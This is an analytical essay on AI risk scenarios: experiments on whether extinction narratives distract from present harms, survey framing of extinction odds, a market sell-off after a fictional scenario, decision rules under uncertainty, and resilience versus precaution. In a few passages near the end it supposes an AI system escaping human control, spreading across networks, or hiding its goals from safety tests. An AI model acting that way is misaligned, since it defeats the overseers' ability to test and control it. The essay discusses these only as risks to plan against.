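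Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes ordinary readers less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

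Each participant joined one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with the opening lines of an article, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about the harm AI does to society now, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any differences between the groups' answers would come from the content rather than the writing style.

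Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column adjusts for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, 69 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce three or four false positives on average.

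| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
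| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Six of the seven results for immediate harm are positive, which suggests that the headlines did not distract people from present harms. The exception is a fall in perceived impact in May, which the larger June study did not repeat. Immediate harms also remained the greater concern in the June study, where participants thought them more likely than existential harm and thought AI more capable of causing them.

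Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, even though they were asked to assume that each outcome had occurred. Many probably let their doubts about whether a catastrophe would happen affect their ratings of how bad it would be, so the ratings probably don't mean that they considered the end of humanity about as serious as biased software.

### What five headlines cannot show

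The participants read the headlines once and answered in the same survey, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or grows with repetition. The control group had also lived through 2023, when many newspapers ran stories about AI and extinction, so the experiments measure the effect of five more headlines, not of years of coverage. Headlines also contain none of the detail that can make a long scenario such as *AI 2027* persuasive.

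People can also worry about two things at once. They can give everything a high score on a rating scale, but a minister's hours and a research funder's budget are fixed. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

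Extreme scenarios could take time away from discussing present harms even if nobody becomes less concerned about those harms. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* pointed out that vivid stories about superintelligence are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. A committee that spends most of a meeting on the easiest topic may run out of time for the others.

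Some critics argue that talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), they would have to show that hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the hype reduced work on present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation of the hype and the talk of extinction, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting race to build AI made people worry about extinction. A study that only compared newspaper coverage or research grants before and after 2023 could not tell these explanations apart.

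Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His experiments support this for individual readers, but a funder with one grant to award still has to choose.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

A researcher could also measure a scenario's effect by asking readers for the probability of extinction, but the answers depend heavily on how the researcher asks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces the results of a tournament from June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and experts on existential risk estimated the chances of various disasters. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates.

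When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than 2 per cent. Depending on how they were asked, the same people would apparently have rated extinction by AI as either a serious risk or less likely than a random newborn becoming president.

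The graduates' view of the risk from AI relative to other dangers changed much less. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million, and the figure for AI was two fifths of the total in one format and half in the other. They seem to have had a rough idea of how AI ranks among threats to humanity, but no stable idea of the absolute probability.

The follow-up introduced the "1 in X" format and examples of rare events at the same time. To separate their effects, a better experiment would also give some people rare examples in percentages and others common examples in odds. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected experts to be less affected because most had already thought about the question, but the follow-up included only members of the public.

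Even surveys that use percentages give different results. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of about 15 per cent among Americans asked about extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. A study of an extreme scenario therefore needs a control group that answers in the same format. If a survey puts the public's estimate of extinction at 2 per cent and readers of a new scenario say 10 per cent, a writer can learn very little about the scenario from the difference.

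### How 32 people read the British scenarios

GO-Science tested its first five scenarios with members of the public before publishing them. The research company Thinks brought together 32 people, chosen for their varied backgrounds and opinions on AI, in three locations. Each person attended two workshops, one in person and one online, so that they had time to reflect. The findings describe participants' opinions but don't include percentages.

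| Scenario | Was it plausible? | How participants felt |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely, and some thought it was already starting | It would be frightening and chaotic, and fear of misuse outweighed hopes for medicine |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | They saw it as inevitable | Worried about unemployment and inequality, though a few expected only "teething problems" |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat, if the government regulated badly | Powerless, and worried about fraud |
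| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Opinions were mixed | Scared of the unknown, with large benefits that were hard to picture |
| AI Disappoints | Opinions were divided | Relieved, with wasted money as the main concern |

The participants preferred the scenario in which AI fails to live up to expectations. One explained that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". But the set they chose from had no largely benign scenario, and the organisers reminded them throughout that this was deliberate. The result could mean that people want AI to disappoint, or only that they prefer disappointment to four alarming alternatives. Showing similar groups the 2026 set, which includes Augmented Growth, would help to show which explanation is right.

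Participants had expressed more concern than excitement about AI before they saw the scenarios, so the scenarios were not the only source of their pessimism. They also found risks easier to imagine than opportunities, which GO-Science attributes partly to the scenarios' focus on risks. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much the scenarios added to the pessimism.

Participants still thought about solutions when faced with frightening scenarios. They wanted regulators to monitor companies and taxes to pay for retraining people who lost their jobs. This is weak evidence that such scenarios don't paralyse people, because the organisers had asked what should be done. The Wild West scenario, with its many companies and foreign states, did make participants feel powerless over how governments and companies develop AI. People may be more discouraged by a scenario in which nobody is clearly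 in charge than by one that describes a larger disaster.

### Fear and willingness to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They argue that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and report that their own tests of messages support this.

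These findings come from organisations that want the public to engage with AI policy, including the Centre for Future Generations, which published its own scenario set. The organisations have a reason to find out which messages work, but they also have a stake in the answer. Greater concern also does not necessarily lead to action, since a person can worry more about losing a job than about extinction and still not write to a politician about either.

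A March 2026 event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that some audiences respond strongly to the extreme case. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded was 70 per cent. Ninety-six per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

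An audience that thought catastrophe very likely still wanted people to prevent it. These answers are consistent because the 70 per cent figure assumes that nobody impedes AI development. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and people can agree that something should be a priority without committing to act on it.

None of these studies gave separate groups an optimistic, a pessimistic and a moderate scenario and then measured trust, support for regulation and willingness to act. Hoes and Gilardi come closest. Their headlines about present harms are less extreme than those about extinction, but they don't describe a moderate future. In the earlier experiments, they also asked about support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article's main text gives no results for either.

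### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, the American investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as if from June 2028. In the story, very capable AI agents replace a large share of white-collar workers, who then stop spending, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). The owners of computing power take the gains from higher productivity while the consumer economy collapses. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls to 3,500 (Turakhiya, *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash*, 2026).

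The next day the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by more than 800 points, and only 27 per cent of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the Citrini report the primary reason, although Citrini had clearly said it was not a prediction. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) said the report had caused share prices to tumble. Bloomberg was more careful, writing that the fall "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

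Although the sequence is clear, it doesn't establish the cause, because investors had another reason to sell that Monday. According to another column on TheStreet Pro, financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to preserve his tariffs. The column attributed some of the damage to the tariffs but more to fears about AI. Investors were also already nervous about AI. Bloomberg described waves of AI-related selling over the previous year, and Fortune (2026) reported that an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer, warning white-collar workers to be afraid, had drawn 85 million views earlier that month.

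The timing of trades can't show whether the scenario caused share prices to fall, because Citrini published it while the stock exchange was closed. A better test would compare companies the scenario described as losers with similar companies it didn't mention, and check whether businesses with little exposure to tariffs also fell. The news reports include the opinions of market watchers, which are some evidence, but they don't make this kind of comparison.

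Even if the scenario did cause much of the fall, investors need not have mistaken it for a forecast. Suppose a company's shares would lose half their value in the Citrini future, and investors raise the probability of that future from 2 to 5 per cent. The shares should fall by about 1.5 per cent, even though investors still think the scenario is very unlikely. Other investors may have thought the story was nonsense and sold because they expected everyone else to sell.

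The episode fits poorly with the idea that extreme scenarios paralyse people. If Citrini had any effect, it was to make investors act within a day. It also prompted a rebuttal by Thursday from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which accused such essays of ignoring basic economics (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). But selling shares is quick and benefits the seller if the fear proves right, whereas supporting a retraining programme or an international treaty is slower and mostly benefits other people.

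Citrini's scenario was also extreme, but it was about unemployment and lost income, which are close to the harms that critics of extinction stories want people to discuss. Evidence about extinction headlines therefore may not apply to every extreme scenario.

### Do moderate scenarios lull people?

The public may well be too relaxed about some of the dangers between everyday harm and extinction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, while members of the public said 35 per cent.

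That gap doesn't show that moderate scenarios caused the complacency, or that the experts are right. The public may have heard fewer stories about disasters of this size. In 2022, by contrast, when the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was above the superforecasters' and not far below the experts'. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

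Even if AI progressed slowly to 2030, the institute's median expert saw a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period by 2050. The figure was 5 per cent if progress was rapid. A reader who took a slow scenario to mean that catastrophe was impossible would be less worried than these experts.

The British workshops offer slight evidence that a mild scenario can have this effect. When participants discussed AI Disappoints, some felt that safety measures and constraints could be relaxed somewhat to gain more of AI's benefits, while others still wanted to put safety first. Relaxing them is reasonable if AI really is weak, and would be a mistake only if people kept that attitude in a future where AI was powerful.

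To check for that mistake, researchers could show one group Augmented Growth, another Take-Off, and a third neither, then ask everyone how much the government should spend on preparing for an AI system that escapes human control. If the Augmented Growth group wanted to spend less than the group that read neither, the moderate scenario would have made them complacent.

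## How the choice of scenarios changes a decision

A misleading scenario set does the most harm when someone acts on it. Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that halves the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $200 billion. If the disaster has probability *p* without the safeguard, the safeguard reduces the expected loss from $200*p* billion to $100*p* billion. A government that cares only about the average result should therefore pay up to $100*p* billion for it.

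| How the scenario set treats the disaster | Probability the planner uses | Most the safeguard is worth ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its estimated probability | 2% | 2 |
| Lists it as one of three scenarios, which the planner weights equally | 33% | 33 |
| Leaves it out | 0 | 0 |

A planner whose set leaves out the disaster will reject the safeguard at $1 billion, although it is worth buying at that price. A planner who weights the three scenarios equally will buy it at $10 billion, which is five times what it is worth. Both mistakes are easy to make, because a set of P10, P50 and P90 leaves out a disaster with a 2 per cent chance, and readers who are given no probabilities tend to weight the scenarios equally.

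The planner needs only a rough probability if the safeguard costs $1 billion. It is then worth buying whenever *p* is above 1 per cent, so an expert who says 2 per cent and one who says 10 per cent can agree to buy it. If it costs $5 billion, the threshold rises to 5 per cent and the two experts disagree about whether to buy it.

Very unlikely disasters can account for much of the expected loss, yet some planners would leave out one with a 2 per cent probability because it sounds negligible. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, finds that "extremely unlikely" outcomes account for about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change. He notes that the IPCC uses this term for anything with a probability of up to 5 per cent, which includes most of the risks that people insure against, such as a car crash or dying in a given year.

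### Four decision rules

Planners can also use rules that need no probabilities. The table below uses invented figures to show the net gain or loss from three AI policies. In this version, the safeguard costs 5 and halves the damage from a disaster rather than the chance of one. Strict limits on AI reduce the damage further but also remove most of the benefits.

| Policy | Slow AI | Moderate AI | Disaster |
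|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | 60 | −200 |
| Safeguard | 5 | 55 | −105 |
| Strict limits | 0 | 5 | −60 |

A government that uses **expected value** chooses the policy with the highest average result, weighted by the probability of each scenario. If the three scenarios have probabilities of 38, 60 and 2 per cent, going ahead scores 35.8, the safeguard 32.8 and strict limits 1.8, so the government goes ahead.

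**Maximin** picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −200, −105 and −60, so the government chooses strict limits.

**Minimax regret** compares each policy with the best one available in the same scenario. The shortfall is the policy's regret, and the rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Going ahead has a regret of 140 in the disaster, and strict limits have a regret of 55 if AI is moderate. The safeguard's largest regret is 45, in the disaster, so the government chooses the safeguard.

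**Satisficing** accepts any policy that meets a set standard. If the government wants to lose no more than 120 in any scenario and gain at least 50 in the moderate AI scenario, only the safeguard qualifies.

The next table shows what each rule chooses when someone changes the scenario set.

| Scenario set | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Go ahead | Strict limits | Safeguard | Safeguard |
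| Original, with equal probabilities | Safeguard | Strict limits | Safeguard | Safeguard |
| Disaster left out | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead or safeguard |
| Disaster ten times as large | Safeguard | Strict limits | Strict limits | None |
| One-in-a-million scenario added | Go ahead | Safeguard | Safeguard | Safeguard |

In the added scenario, a hostile country overtakes the one that limited its AI. Strict limits lead to a loss of 250, the safeguard to a loss of 25 and going ahead to a loss of 20.

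Maximin compares policies only by their worst results, so whoever writes the worst scenario effectively chooses the policy. Even if going ahead gained 600 in the moderate scenario, maximin would still select strict limits. Because the rule ignores how likely each scenario is, a supporter of limits only has to describe a disaster that going ahead would cause, and an opponent only has to describe a worse one that the limits would cause.

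Minimax regret takes account of missed benefits, but its result depends on the largest gap between policies, which is often in the most extreme scenario. Satisficing gives whoever sets the standard some influence over the result. Expected value is the only one of the four rules that gives an improbable scenario less weight, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

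Expected value can also depend on the extreme case alone. Weitzman (2009) showed how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* and called the result the "dismal theorem".

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a standard formula with a risk aversion of 2, people left with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now. People left with a hundredth value it 10,000 times as much.
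2. To decide how much to give up now for the sake of the future, economists average this value over all possible futures.
3. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose spread is known, terrible futures are so rare that they add almost nothing to the average.
4. But nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which include few disasters or none. Allowing for the chance that the true spread is larger than the estimate makes the tail heavy.
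5. In the heavy tail, the value of an extra unit eventually rises faster than the probability falls. Each worse future then adds more to the average than the one before, and the average has no upper limit.

The table illustrates the last step with invented probabilities. Each contribution is the value of an extra unit multiplied by the probability.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Probability, bell curve | Contribution | Probability, heavy tail | Contribution |
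|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | almost 0 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | far smaller | almost 0 | 1 in 81,000 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 million | far smaller | almost 0 | 1 in 256,000 | 391 |

In this heavy tail, the probability falls with the fourth power of the number of tenfold drops in consumption. More evidence raises the power and thins the tail, but with any finite amount of evidence, the contributions eventually grow as consumption falls. If the power were 50 instead of 4, they would shrink until consumption was about a hundred-billionth of today's, then grow.

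Nobody could live on a hundred-billionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman adds a floor below which civilisation ends. He sets the floor by assuming that preventing this end has a very large but finite value. Studies of how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death imply that they value a life at very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. Weitzman supposes that civilisation is worth much more per person, and uses 1,000 times yearly consumption as an example.

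The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer now depends on that value. With a risk aversion of 2, his equations imply that society should be willing to give up a share *Vq*/(1 + *Vq*) of its consumption to remove the risk of catastrophe, where *q* is the probability of the catastrophe and avoiding it is worth *V* times current consumption. In his example, *V* is 1,000 and *q* is half a per cent, so the share is 83 per cent. If *V* is 100 instead, the share falls to 33 per cent, and nobody knows whether either value of *V* is close to correct.

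Weitzman concludes that the burden of proof is on economists who study only the middle of the distribution to explain why the tail doesn't matter. The tail contains the outcomes that could matter most, but people know the least about it because most of what they have observed falls in the middle.

His climate figures are weaker than his theory. He combined 22 studies, added a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, and estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10 °C of warming. He called such estimates "unbelievably crude". They look high compared with the IPCC's current range of 2 to 5 °C, although the IPCC's measure leaves out most of the releases he was worried about.

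He also denied that every frightening story deserves the same treatment. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to put a low probability on a large impact. He thought a climate catastrophe in the next two centuries was about 10,000 times more likely. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible disasters but didn't estimate their probability. His test is how far data and theory limit the probability of the worst outcomes, and by that test AI is closer to climate change than to asteroids.

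### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus agreed that tails can matter a great deal, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives his reasons in more detail.

He uses the example of a city deciding how close to a fault line people may build. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might lead to a minimum distance of 100 metres. The city can then repeat the analysis for earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 and so on. If the distance hardly changes, the tail (the rarest and most severe earthquakes) is irrelevant to the decision. If the distance grows but levels off, the tail matters and the city can still find a best policy. The dismal theorem applies only if the distance keeps growing without end, for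 example from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000.

Scenario writers can use the same test by adding more extreme scenarios, each with an appropriately low probability, until the recommended policy stops changing.

Nordhaus doubts that climate change meets the theorem's conditions. He used temperature and carbon dioxide records from an Antarctic ice core to argue that doubling carbon dioxide cannot cause much more than 12 °C of warming. He also objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of different studies. A small study has a high upper limit because it has little data, and averaging it with a large study's limit discards much of what the large study found. In his example, which combines a study of 10 observations with one of 10,000, the average is more than fifteen times too high.

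An upper limit on warming makes the expected loss less extreme, but it doesn't determine how much damage 12 °C would do. Weitzman had already pointed out that economists simply extend their damage formulas from 2 or 3 °C to much higher temperatures.

Nordhaus looked at 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to judge how heavy the tail of economic losses might be. Output per person fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1 per cent. Beyond that, declines became rarer fairly quickly as their size increased. With a tail like this, the expected value would be infinite only if people had a risk aversion of about 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally observe.

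This is reasonable evidence about national disasters but much weaker evidence about global ones. The worst observations all come from Liberia, and no economic record can include the end of the world economy. Countries in crisis could also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid, which no country could do if they all collapsed at once.

His most useful point for scenario writers is that the theorem doesn't include policies. The size of a disaster matters to a decision only if the options would lead to different results. For example, asteroids could dominate the expected loss, but the largest ones shouldn't affect the choice between policies if no available policy can stop them.

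*High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) examined the dispute by putting heavy-tailed distributions into a model of climate and the economy. The tails strongly affected the welfare estimates, but how much people discount the future could also matter. This fits Nordhaus's middle category, in which the tail is important but not decisive on its own.

Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than their argument suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agreed that tail events need careful analysis and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

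### When the probability is tiny

Nordhaus also shows why a tiny probability of a vast loss should not determine a decision. Suppose an asteroid might destroy everything, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. In the version of the theory without a floor, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so society should spend the money even if the probability has a million zeros after the decimal point. No society does this, and one that did could soon run out of money, because anyone can invent another disaster with a probability above zero.

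Using a finite value solves only part of the problem, because an advocate can always claim a larger loss. If a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion isn't enough to justify a project, the advocate can claim a loss of $1,000 trillion. This raises the expected loss from $1 million to $1 billion without any new evidence. Estimates of very small probabilities can also be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing.

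The objection is strong if the probability is one in a billion but weak if it is 2 per cent, and people disagree about which case applies to AI. College graduates gave a median chance of extinction by AI of 2 per cent in one survey format and 1 in 30 million in another. With *V* at 1,000, Weitzman's formula implies that society should give up 95 per cent of its consumption at the first probability and about 0.003 per cent at the second. A government can look for measures that are worth their cost across a wide range of probabilities, and it shouldn't treat either figure as a budget.

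### Letting the plan choose the scenarios

All of these methods start from outcomes that somebody has already described. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed for deep uncertainty, starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. In 2010 Bryant and Lempert described a way to turn those futures into scenarios, called scenario discovery:

1. Choose a plan and define what counts as failure.
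2. Use a computer model to simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. Mark the simulations in which it fails.
4. Have a program search for a region, defined by ranges of a few inputs, that contains most of the failures and few of the successes.
5. Describe that region in words as a scenario.

The program starts with all the simulations and repeatedly trims a slice from one end of an input's range to raise the share of failures in what remains. Two numbers measure the quality of the remaining region. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and *density* is the share of simulations inside it that are failures.

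*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software package, repeats the analysis using Bryant and Lempert's original data on energy from plant material. The plan failed in 89 of 882 simulations.

| | Plan failed | Plan succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 68 | 27 | 95 |
| Outside the region | 21 | 766 | 787 |
| Total | 89 | 793 | 882 |

Coverage is 68/89, or 76 per cent, and density is 68/95, or 72 per cent. Three inputs define the region, so the scenario is easy to describe: plant material is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and demand barely falls when prices rise. The program also repeated the search on ten random resamples of the data, and those three inputs mattered every time.

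The program found another region with a density of 100 per cent, but it took six inputs to define and its coverage was only 51 per cent, so a planner who used it would have a more complicated story that missed about half of the failures. Slides by Lempert describe a study of electricity costs in which coverage was 67 per cent and density was 70 per cent, a balance similar to that of the three-input region.

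Planners can use coverage to see how many failures a scenario leaves out. The guide's program found no good second region to explain the other 21 failures, so a plan that dealt with this scenario could still fail in other ways.

The density of 72 per cent means that the plan failed in 72 per cent of the simulations in the region. It does not mean that the region is likely or that the plan has a 72 per cent chance of failing, because researchers usually spread the simulations across the possible inputs without regard to how likely each combination is.

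People still have to judge likelihood, but they can do so last and ask a narrower question. If protecting the plan against a group of scenarios is worthwhile whenever that group has at least a 5 per cent chance, experts only have to judge whether its chance reaches 5 per cent. Convergence Analysis similarly argues that an ideal AI strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work only in some, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely. Comparing strategies across scenarios therefore shows forecasters which questions are worth asking.

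Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested simulation-derived scenarios in two experiments and in interviews with decision-makers. Users preferred more accurate scenarios, but students in the demand experiment also liked scenarios that made their forecasts worse.

A treasury could try the method on AI with an economic model like that of Korinek and colleagues. It could vary how fast AI takes over tasks and how quickly people find new work, and mark the cases in which its unemployment scheme runs out of money. The treasury could not use this model to find futures in which an AI system escapes human control, because the model doesn't include them.

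### Resilience and precaution in AI policy

One approach to AI policy is resilience, which means building the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Another is precaution, which means giving up large benefits to make a catastrophe less likely, as with the ten-year delay to superintelligence in *AI 2040*.

The safeguard example shows why people can agree on some measures but not others. Each measure below costs 5 and halves the chance of losing 200, and the moderate scenario has a 60 per cent chance. The measures differ only in their effects in the moderate scenario.

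| Measure | Effect if AI is moderate | Worth it if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard with everyday benefits | Prevents damage of 6 | 1.4% |
| Safeguard with no other effect | None | 5% |
| Delay | Loses benefits of 20 | 17% |

The first measure's everyday benefits are worth 3.6 on average (60 per cent of 6), so preventing disaster has to be worth only the remaining 1.4. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should both support this measure, but they will disagree about the delay.

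Several real measures probably resemble the first row. Protecting computer networks reduces fraud and outages in a future like Open Frontier, and could make it harder for an AI system to spread in one like Take-Off. Hospitals and power companies that can run without AI would cope better with an ordinary failure, and could disconnect a system that nobody trusts any more.

Safety tests for AI systems may be useful in even more scenarios. Convergence Analysis cites Anthropic's plan for three possibilities, in which making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or extremely hard. If it is easy, tests can show that a system is safe. If it is extremely hard, tests can provide convincing evidence of the difficulty, which governments would need before agreeing to something as costly as a delay. This assumes that the tests work on a system that might hide its goals.

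Other measures help in extreme scenarios but make middle cases worse. Banning freely available powerful models would keep them from some attackers, but small firms would lose cheap tools and the largest companies would face less competition. A ban could also reduce one extreme risk, misuse, while increasing another, the concentration of power. Weitzman raised the same problem in climate policy, asking how the tail risks of warming compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

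The case for a delay also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Convergence Analysis points out that people might prefer artificial general intelligence to arrive in 20 years instead of five, but this preference could reverse if making it safe turns out to be easy. A planner who tests a delay in scenarios that vary only speed, and then in scenarios that vary only difficulty, would miss this.

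The value of a delay also depends on how much it reduces the chance of disaster. If other countries continued and the delay reduced that chance by a twentieth instead of a half, it would save only 10*p*, which is less than the example's costs of 17 at any probability. An agreement that included every leading developer could be worth far more than one country acting alone.

Resilience works only if people survive the first failures and have time to learn from them. That is a reasonable assumption for fraud, outages and most job losses, but not for extinction or a permanent seizure of power. The case for precaution is therefore strongest for irreversible outcomes, provided they are likely enough and precaution would make a real difference.

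Waiting for better evidence can be sensible when a warning is likely to arrive before the damage. Weitzman noted that both waiting and acting carry risks, since greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, but spending on clean energy could prove unnecessary and impossible to recover. AI decisions also differ in how easily they can be reversed, since a government can lift a delay but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

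Instead of pausing now or doing nothing, governments could prepare for a pause by keeping track of the largest computing centres, agreeing with other countries on what would trigger one, and practising how to carry it out. If these preparations cost 1, a disaster would cost 100, and a warning would come in time to prevent it in half of the cases, preparing would save an average of 50*p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. The preparations would be worth it if *p* was above 2 per cent, before counting the cost of the pause itself and of false alarms.
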